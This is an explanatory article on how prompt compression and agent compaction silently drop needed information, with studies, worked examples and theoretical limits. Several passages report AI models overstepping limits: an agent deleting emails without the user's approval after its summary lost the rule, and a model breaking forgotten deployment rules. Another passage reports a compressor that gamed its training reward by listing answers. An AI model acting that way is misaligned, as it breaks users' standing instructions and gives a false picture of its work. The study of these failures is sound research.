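# Lossy prompt compression and verbatim preservation: when shortening an LLM's input drops information it needs

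## What is prompt compression, and what does it mean to lose information silently?

Prompt compression is any method that shortens a text before a large language model (LLM) reads it. The text might be a contract, search results, a shop's returns policy or the record of an AI agent's earlier actions. Developers compress text to save time and money, to stay within the model's input limit, and because models often use short inputs better than long ones. Sometimes compression removes a fact, definition or rule that the task depends on. The model usually still writes a fluent answer from the text it has, whereas a conventional program that cannot find a file it needs stops and reports an error. The loss is silent when it produces no error, warning or refusal.

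### Tokens and the context window

An LLM reads text in tokens, which are usually whole words or parts of words. Everything the model reads for one response is its context, including the developer's instructions, the user's question, any documents, and the earlier conversation. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Compaction Theory* that the window limits the model, not the software around it. An application can store more text than the window holds, but for every call it has to build an input that fits.

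Context windows have grown fast. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, traces the jump from about 128,000 tokens to a million to Google's Gemini 1.5, and recalls the hope at the time that developers could put everything into the context and let the model sort through it. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, estimate about 1.33 tokens per English word, which makes *War and Peace* about 753,000 tokens long. The whole novel fits in GPT-5.6 Sol's window of 1.05 million tokens, but only about a quarter of it fits in Claude Opus 4.5's window of 200,000. An agent is an application that calls an LLM repeatedly and carries out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file or running a command. Because it adds each result to the context of the next call, it can outgrow even the largest windows.

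### Why developers shorten inputs

A model can't accept input longer than its context window. When Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tried to load 8,000 facts about drugs (about 216,000 tokens) into the 200,000-token window of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the request failed. Other software shortens the input instead. When a context grew too long for a model, Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, kept the most recent tokens and dropped the earlier ones, a crude form of compression. Unlike a failed request, this loss can go unnoticed.

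Shorter inputs also save money. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the provider bills an agent's input again on every call, with a discount for text it has cached. Long inputs also make output more expensive to produce, because each new token takes more computation when more tokens precede it. On rented hardware, Belcak and colleagues found that using a window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000 made each generated token cost 3.6 times as much for GLM 5.2 and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Customers seldom notice, because providers usually charge the same price per token at any length.

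Compression itself takes money and time. Tirmazi and colleagues work through a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history on Claude Fable 5, at the same prices of $10 and $50 per million input and output tokens. Reading the history to summarise it costs $8. Writing a 100,000-token summary costs $5 and takes about 26 minutes at about 65 tokens a second. The total is $13 for a retained fraction (compressed length divided by original length) of 0.125. This is easily worth paying once, because the input for each later call costs $1 instead of $8, so without caching the summary has paid for itself by the second call. Paying $13 for every question would be far too expensive, so agents do not write a fresh summary from the full history each time. Most keep the history in storage and from then on send the model only the summary.

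Accuracy is the most contested reason for compressing prompts. A model's recall and reasoning worsen as its context grows, which engineers call context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes this to the transformer, the design LLMs share, in which every token attends to every other, creating n² pairs for n tokens. It also points to training data, which contains far fewer long texts than short ones.

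Zeng and colleagues measured the drop by keeping fifteen tasks fixed and enlarging only the data around them. In one task, the agent must collect final-exam details from a course website and an inbox into a spreadsheet, and the researchers could add courses and emails without changing the request. When the agent needed to read 8,000 tokens in total, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of the tasks. At 128,000 tokens it completed 34%. GPT-5.2 fell from 72% to 38.7%. Part of the drop came from agents leaving work undone rather than misreading text, since past 96,000 tokens they mostly stopped making more tool calls although there was more to look through. The drop is smaller in plain question answering. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models lost a median of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and most of them invented more answers about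 things absent from the documents.

For simple lookup, however, long contexts now barely reduce the best models' accuracy. Zahn and Chana found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly up to 7,000 facts, or 97.5% of its window, though they had expected recall to decay as they added facts. On OpenAI's test of picking the right item out of eight similar ones in a long conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% at 512,000 to a million; its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% and 96.3%. Models do worse when they have to combine evidence. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) asked models whether a chain of citations connects one scientific paper to another, with every citation listed in the context. Accuracy fell as the chain grew longer, and at 16 or 32 papers the GPT-5.6 models answered yes-or-no questions no better than chance, mostly by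 answering no. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that three recent models also made least use of evidence in the middle of the input, even in contexts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Context rot is therefore a stronger reason to trim material that an agent has to reason over than to shorten a document that the model will search for one fact.

### Ways of shortening, and whether the original survives

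Selection keeps some of the original words, sentences or passages and deletes the rest. Summarisation has a model write new, shorter text to replace the original. Learned-vector methods convert the text into a short series of numerical vectors, which the reader model (the LLM that answers from the compressed context) receives in place of the words. Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, trained such compressors at retained fractions from 0.25 down to about 0.06. KV-cache deletion leaves the text unchanged and discards entries from the KV cache, the model's stored internal representation of the tokens it has read. A person can proofread a selection or a summary against its source, but not vectors or a cache with entries missing.

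Compaction applies these methods to a running agent's history, then replaces that history in the context with the shortened version. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI use summarisation by default, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). A simpler alternative is to clear old tool results by a fixed rule.

All these kinds of compression are normally lossy, meaning that nobody can rebuild the original from the short version. Lossless encoding keeps all the information but uses fewer tokens. For example, if a contract repeats a company's nine-word name four hundred times, a developer can replace the name with a three-letter abbreviation and define it once at the top, and a reader can still restore every word. Recoverable compression puts a lossy short version in the context and stores the exact original outside it, where the model can fetch it.

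Lossy compression is easy to mistake for lossless encoding. *Telegraph English* (2026) describes a scheme for rewriting prose in terse symbols. In one case, the scheme shortened a legal deadline of "30 calendar days after receipt of written notice" to "30D-AFTER-NOTICE". The short version no longer shows whether these are calendar days or business days, which was the test question, even though it looks like the same deadline.

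Storing the original text makes compression recoverable only if the model can reach that text. The coding agents that Tirmazi and colleagues describe keep the whole history but work from the summary alone. OpenAI has begun to offer a different arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, in which the model keeps notes and can search its earlier context windows for details that the notes missed. Even then, the model needs some cue to search. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case study of compaction in coding agents, points out that an agent unaware of what it has lost has little reason to look for it.

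### An invented example: the sale jacket

Suppose a shop gives its customer-service assistant the following policy (the shop and the policy are invented):

> We refund any item returned within 30 days. We exchange sale items but do not refund them. Refunds go to the card used for the purchase.

A compressor deletes the middle sentence without seeing the customer's question. The remaining two sentences read like a complete policy. A customer then asks for a refund on a jacket she bought in last week's sale.

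The assistant may wrongly promise her a full refund. It has correctly applied the policy in its context, which gives no hint of an exception. *Telegraph English* measured this type of error with 4,081 questions about key facts. GPT-4.1-nano answered 187 of them, or 4.6%, correctly from the original text and wrongly from the compressed text, and the failures clustered around dates, units and qualifying conditions. Learned vectors can fail the same way. The failures listed in *LatentPress* (2026) include blank outputs and endless repetition, which anyone would notice, but also well-formed answers containing the wrong fact.

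The assistant may also give the right answer without evidence for it. Many shops refuse refunds on sale items, so a model may tell her that she can only exchange the jacket, which happens to be this shop's rule too. Anyone who compares this answer with the one from the full policy will find no difference and conclude that the compression did no harm. Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, call this silent evidence loss, where the supporting evidence is gone but the reader model's answer stays the same. Their example is a US travel guide that loses the sentence telling visitors to drive on the right. One model still answers "the right" by default, while another, given the same shortened guide, defaults to "the left". On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, about one in five correct answers stayed the same when the researchers replaced the context with one that no longer had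 enough information to answer the question.

If the assistant can issue refunds as well as discuss them, it may break a rule by paying the customer. The payment can go through without a person ever seeing a questionable reply. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of failure with a side constraint, a user's standing rule about how to do a task. They told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the rule.

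Some losses are easy to notice. When Zahn and Chana had Claude compress 2,000 drug facts into a summary at a retained fraction of about 0.03, the model could answer only 40% of their questions. For the other 60%, it replied that it did not have the information, and it made nothing up. They also planted 20 project rules in a long conversation, such as deploying only to servers in the EU. After three rounds of compaction, 46% of the rules survived, and the model kept working with full confidence and broke the ones it had lost. The most likely explanation for the contrast is that a question about a missing number exposes the gap, whereas nobody asks about a rule when it should apply. The loss in the refund case is even harder to notice, because a customer does ask, but the model answers with the general 30-day rule in place of the missing exception.

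### The case for shortening and the case against

*From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) argues that too much compression breaks the chain of evidence behind an answer, while too little adds delay, memory use and noise. Researchers disagree about which problem is worse in practice. Belcak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on software, research and long-document tasks with frequent compaction. They found little or no loss of accuracy and question whether anyone needs models with long contexts. However, their agents could reopen the source files, so they could often recover details missing from a summary. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports the opposite result, with agents doing best when their history was left whole. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third with the full history and by half with a compressed one. Padding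 the history with extra text did not make the decline significantly steeper, so length did not explain the decline in that experiment, and shortening the history did not prevent it.

Anthropic's engineers, who recommend compaction, warn that an aggressive version can discard details whose importance only becomes clear later. The sale-item sentence is such a detail. It is about 13 tokens long, so at $10 per million tokens, keeping it costs the shop roughly a hundredth of a cent per conversation. The $80 lost by wrongly refunding one jacket would pay for keeping the sentence in some 600,000 conversations. But the shop cannot know in advance which sentence a customer will need, so by the same reasoning it should keep all of them. That is cheap for a page of policy, but very expensive for 800,000 tokens of history that an agent would have to reread at every step.

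## How do compressors choose what to remove?

The first compression methods built for LLM prompts ranked words by how easy they are to guess and removed the most predictable ones. If a language model can predict a word from the words before it, the model reading the compressed prompt can probably do without it. Later methods train a small model to pick which words to keep, take the user's question into account when ranking, or have an LLM write a summary. The scores published in 2023 and 2024 are out of date because they were measured with GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries, but the compressors are still around. *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (2026) benchmarked four from LLMLingua, the best-known family.

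### Deleting the most predictable words

Li, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models*, introduced a method named Selective Context, which scores words by their self-information. The self-information of a token is

I(token) = −log₂ P(token | the tokens before it),

measured in bits, where P is the probability that a language model assigns to the token. A token with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10 bits. The scores add up, so a phrase scores the sum of its tokens.

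The method first uses a small model such as LLaMA-7B to score every token. It scores one sentence at a time because models tend to give later text lower scores. A grammar tool then groups tokens into noun phrases and adds up the scores within each phrase, while every other word remains its own unit. Finally, the software ranks the units and deletes those below a chosen percentile.

Suppose the invented shop from the previous section adds a line about its founder to its rule on sale items:

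> We exchange sale items but do not refund them. Our founder was Ottoline.

With invented but plausible probabilities, the scores come out like this:

| Unit | Probability | Self-information (bits) | Kept at the 50th percentile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 1/8 | 3 | no |
| exchange | 1/512 | 9 | yes |
| sale items | 1/256 × 1/4 | 10 | yes |
| but | 1/16 | 4 | yes |
| do | 1/8 | 3 | no |
| not | 0.9 | 0.15 | no |
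| refund | 1/32 | 5 | yes |
| them | 1/2 | 1 | no |
| Our founder | 1/32 × 1/512 | 14 | yes |
| was | 1/4 | 2 | no |
| Ottoline | 1/4096 | 12 | yes |

The middle score of the eleven is 4 bits, so the software keeps every unit with 4 bits or more and produces:

> exchange sale items but refund. Our founder Ottoline

The rule now means the opposite of what the shop wrote, yet the filter kept the founder's name, which no customer will ask about. The score of 0.15 bits for "not" is correct, because anyone who reads "We exchange sale items but do" can supply the next word. But the filter also deleted "do", which was the clue. Self-information measures how surprising a word is, and an unsurprising word can still decide what a sentence means. Summing the scores makes this worse, because a two-word phrase gets the bits of both words while "not" gets only its own.

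Li and colleagues tested Selective Context by comparing a model's answers from the compressed text with its answers from the full text. Deleting half the content reduced memory use by 36% and running time by 32%. It lowered BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, by only 0.023. That is weak evidence that the facts survived, because BERTScore changes little with deletions of any kind. In a separate comparison, also with half the content removed, Selective Context scored 0.900 and random deletion scored 0.873.

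### Splitting the budget: LLMLingua

*LLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu et al., 2023) kept the same principle but scored tokens by perplexity. The perplexity of a single token is 1/P, or 2 to the power of its self-information, so both measures rank tokens in the same order. It added a budget for each section of the prompt and a correction for words already removed.

LLMLingua divides a prompt into an instruction, worked examples and a question, and gives each a token budget. By default, the instruction keeps 85% of its tokens, the question keeps 90%, and the examples get what is left. For example, suppose a 2,000-token prompt has 100 tokens in the instruction, 100 in the question and 1,800 in the examples, and the target is to keep 20% of it, or 400 tokens. The instruction gets 85 tokens and the question gets 90, which leaves 225 for the examples, or 12.5% of their original length. LLMLingua first drops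 whole examples, keeping those with the highest perplexity until they fill twice their budget, here 450 tokens. It then prunes the remaining text token by token.

In its token-level step, LLMLingua splits the text into 100-token segments and scores each segment as a continuation of the compressed version of the earlier ones. If a word's clue was removed from an earlier segment, the word becomes surprising again and is more likely to be kept. Within a segment, however, the model still scores each token against the original wording. Both of the shop's sentences fit in one segment, so "not" would still follow an intact "do" and score 0.15 bits.

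On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 78.85% of the problems with 2,366 tokens of worked examples, 77.33% with LLMLingua's 117-token version (a retained fraction of 0.05), and 48.75% with no examples. The examples all teach the same procedure, so most of their text is redundant, which is rarely true of the clauses in a contract. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks, LLMLingua reduced accuracy from 70.07% to 56.85% at a retained fraction of 0.14. Selective Context scored 44.20% on GSM8K at a similar length to LLMLingua's shortest prompt, which was lower than the score with no examples.

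### Using the question: LongLLMLingua

Neither method considers the user's question when it prunes a document. In a test where only one of many documents held the answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with documents pruned by either method than with no documents. *LongLLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore added the question to the pruning process at two points.

LongLLMLingua first chooses which documents to keep by measuring how well each one predicts the question. Measuring how well the question predicts each document gives nearly equal scores, because most of a long document has nothing to do with the question. LongLLMLingua keeps the highest-scoring documents, moves them to the front, where models use evidence best, and gives them a larger share of the token budget.

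To choose tokens, LongLLMLingua computes each token's perplexity with and without the question and keeps the tokens whose perplexity falls most when the question is included. LongLLMLingua calls this difference contrastive perplexity and shows that it is equivalent to a standard measure of association between the token and the question.

This corrects one of the two mistakes in the shop's text. Suppose a customer asks whether she can get a refund on a jacket from the sale. With her question in front of the text, the probability of "refund" might rise from 1/32 to 1/4, so the word scores 3 bits, the fall in its self-information. The probability of the name "Ottoline" barely changes, so it scores close to zero and the compressor removes it. But "not" had only 0.15 bits of self-information without the question. Self-information cannot fall below zero, so no question can give "not" a score above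 0.15. The same limit keeps the score low for any word that was easy to guess without the question.

With the relevant document in tenth place, LongLLMLingua raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance by up to 21.4% while using about a quarter of the tokens. Compression can also remove part of a name. In one example, it shortened Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen to "Wilhelmgen", and the model copied the fragment into its answer. Jiang and colleagues' software looks up such fragments in the original prompt and restores the full name in the finished answer. This step cannot restore a condition that the model never read.

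### Training a model to keep or drop

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) objected in *LLMLingua-2* that a word's predictability depends only on the words before it, and that nobody had shown predictability to be the right criterion for compression. They trained a classifier instead. GPT-4 shortened transcripts of city council meetings from the MeetingBank collection, in chunks of up to 512 tokens, with instructions to delete words but not reorder, change or add any. Software then labelled every word of the original as kept or dropped, and a small model that reads in both directions learned to predict the labels. To compress a new text, the software keeps the words that the model rates most likely to be kept, in their original order, up to the target length.

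When the classifier kept 32% of the text, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 86.9% of questions about the transcripts correctly, compared with 87.8% from the full text. With Selective Context and LLMLingua, which kept about 40% of the text, it answered 66.3% and 67.5% correctly. The classifier had been trained on the same kind of document used in this test.

The classifier learned from text that GPT-4 had shortened, so it can be no better than GPT-4 at keeping needed information. In one example from the paper, a city manager's report recommends three resolutions: joining the Victory Pace program, joining the California First program, and admitting certain properties to the California Hero program. The shortened text still mentions three resolutions but leaves out the one on Victory Pace. Pan and colleagues use the example to illustrate a different problem, matching the shortened words to their originals.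 They discarded the 5% of training examples with the most new words and the 10% with the worst-matched labels. Those filters catch words that GPT-4 invented and labels that the software misplaced, but not facts that GPT-4 left out.

Compressors can still drop negations too. *Cmprsr* (Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues, 2025) includes a transcript of a business meeting in which some customers found a software update confusing and "felt they weren't adequately trained". An LLMLingua compressor cut the transcript to about half its length and kept only "trained" from that phrase.

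### Keeping whole sentences: Provence

Compressors that delete whole sentences avoid dropping a "not" from a sentence they keep. In *Provence*, Chirkova, Formal and colleagues (2025) built a sentence selector for systems that search a collection of documents and pass the results to an LLM. They took questions from a large set of web searches and fetched five passages for each. They then told Llama-3-8B to answer from each passage alone and cite the sentences it used, and they labeled the cited sentences as ones to keep in the training data.

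A small model then learned to reproduce these labels. It reads the question and one passage together and gives each token a probability of belonging in the answer's evidence. Provence keeps a sentence if more than half its tokens score above a threshold. It can keep any number of sentences, including none, whereas some earlier selectors kept a fixed number for every passage. Provence took 25 seconds to process 50 questions with their search results, compared with 194 for LongLLMLingua. Many search systems already run a model that re-ranks results by relevance, and Provence can do that job in the same pass, so the pruning adds almost no computation.

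For the question about the jacket, the sentence on sale items is the obvious one to cite, so Provence would very likely keep it whole. *XProvence* (2026), a multilingual successor, points out that reading the passage as a unit also lets the model use links between sentences. For example, a pronoun may refer to something in the previous sentence. The model can't use links to text outside the passage, which was at most ten sentences long during training. It can therefore remove a definition elsewhere in the document but keep the rule that depends on it, a loss called referential dangling.

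Question-aware methods also have to run again for every new question, and they cannot run before the question exists. An agent that shortens its history in the middle of a task has this problem, because it does not yet know what information it will need.

### Rewriting with a trained compressor

Cmprsr, published in 2025, compresses text without using the question. It is a version of the small open model Qwen3-4B that Zakazov and colleagues trained to rewrite text at a requested length. It can shorten text by changing words as well as deleting them. With a target of keeping 30% of the meeting, it turned the customers' complaint into "untrained", and with a target of 50%, into "not adequately trained".

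They first tested 25 existing models as compressors and found them poor at hitting a target length. When asked to keep half of a meeting transcript, GPT-4.1-mini kept about a third. When the target was to keep 30% or 50% of the text, readers answered more questions correctly from LLMLingua-2's output than from any LLM's. At the 50% target, most of the LLMs cut more than requested, which may explain part of the gap.

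In the first stage of Cmprsr's training, Qwen3-4B learned to imitate compressions written by GPT-4.1-mini, with the exact length stated in each prompt. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded it for staying within the target length and preserving content. The first version of the content reward measured whether a reader could answer a question from the compressed text, but Cmprsr learned to earn this reward by writing out many possible answers instead of compressing the passage. The replacement reward rises with the average log probability that a reader model, given only the compressed text, assigns to the words of a summary of the original. If every word had a probability of one half, the reward would be 1/(1 + 0.69), or about 0.59 out of a maximum of 1.

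Cmprsr's advantage over LLMLingua-2 varies a good deal with the material. At a target retained fraction of 0.3, it scored 0.35 against 0.33 on questions about meeting transcripts and 0.19 against 0.20 on questions about the longer documents in LongBench. On short GSM8K prompts it scored 46% against 13%. LLMLingua had seemed almost lossless on GSM8K in 2023 while keeping a far smaller fraction of the prompt, but that prompt contained 2,366 tokens of worked examples, and a short prompt has much less repetition to remove.

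### How coding agents summarise their own history

Deployed agents mostly let a general-purpose LLM with a fixed prompt choose what to remove. Compaction starts when the history approaches the limit of the context window. According to its *Compaction Reference*, Pi, a coding agent made by Earendil, by default compacts when fewer than 16,384 tokens remain free, which is after about 984,000 tokens in a million-token window. Codex sets a threshold for each model below the size of that model's context window. Claude Code compacts as it nears the limit, and users can choose an earlier point.

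Codex, which is open source, prompts the model to write a "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task". The prompt lists what to include, such as progress and key decisions, constraints and user preferences, and the remaining work. Codex then builds the new context from its initial instructions, up to 20,000 tokens of the user's recent messages, and the summary. It keeps the model's own replies and command output only as far as the summary mentions them.

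With OpenAI's own models, Codex now calls an OpenAI service instead, which returns a shorter list of items to replace the conversation (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The list includes an encrypted item that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". Users can proofread the summary that the published prompt produces, but not this encrypted item.

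Pi stores its summary as plain text under fixed headings for the goal, constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps and critical context. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) compares a good summary to the briefing one shift of workers gives the next. Pi requests the summary in a separate call that tells the model it is a summarisation assistant, not a coding assistant. Pi also keeps about 20,000 tokens of the most recent messages word for word, usually 5 to 20 turns. Software compiles the lists of files the agent has read and changed, so they do not depend on what the model includes in the summary.

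The summariser does not receive the whole history, however. To keep the request small, Pi cuts every tool result to its first 2,000 characters, or roughly 350 words, and notes how many characters it removed. If an error message comes at the end of a long test log, the summariser never receives it, so rewording the prompt cannot get it into the summary. An agent that needs the error later has to run the test again.

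Claude Code reloads some material after summarizing a conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, it restores most of what it loaded at the start of the session, including the project's main instruction file, and re-reads up to five files that it changed or read, choosing the most recently modified. For a file of more than 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path. Instructions for particular folders or file types enter the context as part of the conversation, so Claude Code summarizes them with everything else. Whether a rule survives word for word therefore depends on which file the user wrote it in. Users can also steer the summary, for example by telling Claude Code to focus on a particular bug.

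Some agents delete old tool results before they summarize. Claude Code first tries steps that need less computation, such as shortening large outputs in place, and the open-source agent OpenCode can remove the outputs of old calls, as Tirmazi and colleagues describe. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a similar function that developers who build on its models can switch on, which clears older tool results once the context passes a threshold the developer sets. Clearing keeps the record that the call took place, and Anthropic presents it as a way to drop results that the agent can fetch again. That works for an unchanged file, but less well for a web page that has changed or a test run on code that the agent has since rewritten.

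### Learned vectors and cache deletion

In learned-vector methods, training determines what the compressed version keeps. Gist tokens, introduced in 2023, are a few special tokens that stand in for a prompt. The model learns to produce the same output from them as from the full text. xRAG represents each retrieved document with a single vector. Zakazov and colleagues note that these methods need access to the reader model's internals, which customers of a commercial service do not have.

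Methods that delete KV-cache entries usually start with those that have received little attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it produces new ones. In a study of eight coding sessions, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that past attention is a good guide to what an agent will use next (*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents*). They ranked the parts of each history by recent attention and kept the top 10% of the text, which covered about 68% of the file names, functions and other identifiers that came up in the next turn, weighted by rarity. A ranking made with knowledge of the next turn covered 71%.

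A new request can change which parts of the history matter. When Yang and colleagues held the history fixed and asked about a different file, 10.1% of the model's attention moved to other parts of the history, compared with 5.3% when they only rephrased the request. Methods that choose which cache entries to keep based on one question lose accuracy when later questions differ, and the deleted entries cannot be recovered. Yang and colleagues' method stores the attention scores with the full text and selects again for each request, always including every user message.

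### What each method optimises and what it never checks

LLMLingua (Jiang et al.) rightly aims to make the reader model's output from the compressed prompt match its output from the original as closely as possible. But its pruning step uses a small model's perplexity scores and does not run the reader model, so it cannot detect that an answer has changed. LLMLingua-2 is trained on examples of compression, but its training loss weights every word equally, so wrongly dropping "not" is penalised no more than wrongly dropping "the". Cmprsr's training does use a reader model, but the reward covers only what a summary of the text would include, and a summary of a returns policy might well leave out the sale-item exception. Agents have a summariser that can follow instructions about what matters, but Pi's documented procedure rebuilds the context without first comparing the summary with the history.

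| Method | What it optimises | What it never checks |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Context, LLMLingua | Surprise per token, as measured by a small model | Whether a predictable word reverses the meaning |
| LongLLMLingua | How much the question reduces a token's surprise | Whether a predictable word limits the answer |
| LLMLingua-2 | Agreement with GPT-4's deletions | Whether GPT-4 deleted a fact |
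| Provence | Agreement with the sentences that Llama-3-8B cited | Whether a cited sentence depends on text outside the passage |
| Cmprsr | Target length and the likelihood of a summary | Details that the summary omits |
| Summaries in coding agents | The model's reading of a fixed prompt | Whether the summary agrees with the history |
| Gist tokens and similar vectors | The same output as from the full text, on training tasks | Whether a particular fact is still in the vectors |
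| KV-cache deletion | Attention received so far | Whether a later question needs a deleted entry |

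## How much must be kept to answer questions that have not been asked yet?

An agent that compacts its history has to choose what to keep before the user's next message arrives. If a later answer is wrong, the summariser may have chosen badly, or no summary of that length could have held the answer. Tirmazi and colleagues separate these cases by working out how short a summary can be and still succeed. They describe compaction as a game against an opponent who asks the questions, and show that computer scientists had already studied the same problem under another name.

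### Two games

Both games begin with a set of items, such as variable names, error messages, decisions and instructions. Each item takes up some space, and the budget limits the total space the short version may use. In the Context Selection Game, the player keeps some items and drops the rest. The player then receives a question and scores between 0 and 1 for how well the kept items answer it. The error is 1 minus the score.

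In the Context Generation Game, the player may write any message that fits the budget. The player designs a condenser, which turns the items into the message, and an interpreter, which answers the question from the message alone. In a coding agent, the condenser is the call that writes the summary and the interpreter is the later call that reads it. A list of kept items is one kind of message, so the best generation method never needs a larger budget than the best selection method. LLMLingua is a selection method because it only deletes text.

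The difficulty also depends on who picks the question. Suppose the shop's assistant has ten rules but room for only five, and always answers wrongly when the rule it needs is missing. If 90% of customers ask about the same five rules, the shop can keep those five and expect an error of 0.1. This is the random setting, in which questions follow a known pattern and the goal is a low average error.

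In the worst-case setting, an opponent picks the question the method handles worst, without seeing which rules it kept. The opponent would ask about one of the five unpopular rules that the shop dropped, so the error rises to 1. The shop can lower it to 0.5 by keeping five rules at random, which gives every rule a 50% chance of being kept. Reaching the same target error takes at least as large a budget in the worst case as it does with random questions.

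The games cover a single compaction. Agents compact repeatedly, and each pass works from the previous one's output, so a single pass is the most favourable case for the agent.

### Alice, Bob and the shortest message

Communication complexity is the study of how many bits two people must exchange to solve a problem together. In the one-way version, Alice has some data, and Bob has a question about it that Alice does not know. She sends Bob one message, and he must answer from that message alone. The one-way communication complexity of a set of questions is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error within a chosen limit, when the two have agreed on the best possible plan beforehand.

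Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest message equals the smallest budget in the generation game. If a condenser and interpreter stay within the error limit on a budget of B bits, Alice can use the condenser to write a summary and send it to Bob, who can use the interpreter to answer. Alice and Bob then make the same errors as the condenser and interpreter, with a message of B bits, so the shortest message is no longer than the smallest summary.

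Conversely, the best plan for Alice and Bob gives a compression method, with her half as the condenser and his half as the interpreter. The summary is as long as her message and the answers are the same, so the smallest summary is no longer than the shortest message. The shortest message is also no longer than the smallest summary, so the two lengths are equal. If a method makes random choices, both versions can use the same coin tosses, and the argument holds for every outcome. It therefore covers both random and worst-case questions.

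The two problems differ only in their names, so known results about Alice and Bob also apply to summaries. Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 on/off settings, and the user may ask about any one of them. There are 2^1000 possible combinations. If two combinations had the same summary, the reader would give the same answer for both when asked about a setting where they differ, and one answer would be wrong. Every combination therefore needs its own summary, which takes 1,000 bits. A summariser that knew which setting the user would ask about could store the answer in one bit.

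A lower bound like this on summary length applies to every reader, however capable. An upper bound, which shows that some summary of a given length is enough, is weaker in practice. It guarantees that a suitable condenser and interpreter exist, but an LLM might be unable to carry out their procedures. The theorem also does not cover an opponent who reads the summary before choosing a question, which Tirmazi and colleagues list as an open problem.

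### When writing beats selecting

Generation can need a much smaller budget than selection. For example, suppose a catalogue has 1,024 possible items, each with a 10-bit name (2^10 = 1,024). A conversation mentions anywhere from none to all of them, and the question is which ones. A generation method can send 1,024 bits, one per catalogue entry, with a 1 for each item mentioned, and the reader can always recover the exact set.

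A selection method has to keep the items themselves, and in the worst case it must keep all of them, at a cost of 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 bits. A catalogue of two items, A and B, shows why:

- If the conversation mentions nothing, the method keeps nothing.
- If it mentions only A, the method must keep A, because an empty selection already means "nothing".
- If it mentions only B, the method must keep B for the same reason.
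- If it mentions both, every smaller selection already has another meaning, so the method must keep both.

By the same reasoning, selection needs n log₂ n bits for n items and generation needs n, so selection needs ten times as many bits for 1,024 items.

This advantage holds only if the reader already has the catalogue and the answer must be exact for every possible conversation. If a conversation mentions only 20 items, their names take 200 bits, compared with 1,024 for the row. Selection takes more bits only when the conversation mentions more than 102 items. Nobody has yet worked out in general for which sets of questions generation takes fewer bits than selection, or how many fewer.

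### Checking dependencies against any list

Some questions leave almost no room for compression. Tirmazi and colleagues imagine an agent that scans a code repository and records its external dependencies. After compaction, the user provides a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the repository depends on any of them.

The user's list could contain a single package, and that package could be any in existence. To answer every such question correctly, a reader must be able to tell from the summary whether the repository uses any given package. That reader could reconstruct the full list of dependencies, so the summary has to contain it in some form. If N is the number of dependencies and each package has an m-bit identifier, the summary needs at least N × (m − log₂ N) bits. For 1,000 dependencies with 64-bit identifiers, that is about 54,000 bits, against 64,000 for the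 plain list, so even a perfect summary could save no more than about 16%.

Accepting occasional false alarms helps only while the user's list is short. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a match, a list of 100 harmless packages produces at least one false alarm 63% of the time. Keeping the chance of any false alarm to 1% for a list of 10,000 packages requires a false-match rate of about one in a million per check. A Bloom filter, the standard data structure for this, then needs about 29 bits per dependency, or 29,000 bits in all. That is less than half the size of the plain list, but the filter must grow with the length of the user's list, and the saving disappears if that list can be of any length.

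These limits apply only to what the summary holds, so they do not bind an agent that can reopen the repository's dependency file. They also would not have applied if the user had supplied the list of flawed packages before compaction, because the summariser could then have checked the dependencies against it and stored the yes-or-no answer in one bit.

### A test of a commercial summariser

The minimum budget lets us measure how far a real summariser is from the best one. Tirmazi and colleagues tested Anthropic's compaction endpoint, running Claude Opus 4.8, on a conversation containing 15,000 web addresses (URLs), about 500,000 tokens. Their prompt told the model that every later question would be about whether a URL was in the set, and that it could use whatever representation worked best. They then asked 200 questions, each in a separate request containing only the summary. Half were about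 URLs from the set and half about other URLs from the same public collection. They repeated the test with three random samples, then ran a control with the full set left in the context.

| Run | Size (kilobits) | Unlisted URLs accepted | Listed URLs rejected | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 14.3 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.505 |
| Sample 2 | 13.6 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.535 |
| Sample 3 | 14.8 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.555 |
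| Full set, no compaction | 7,280 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

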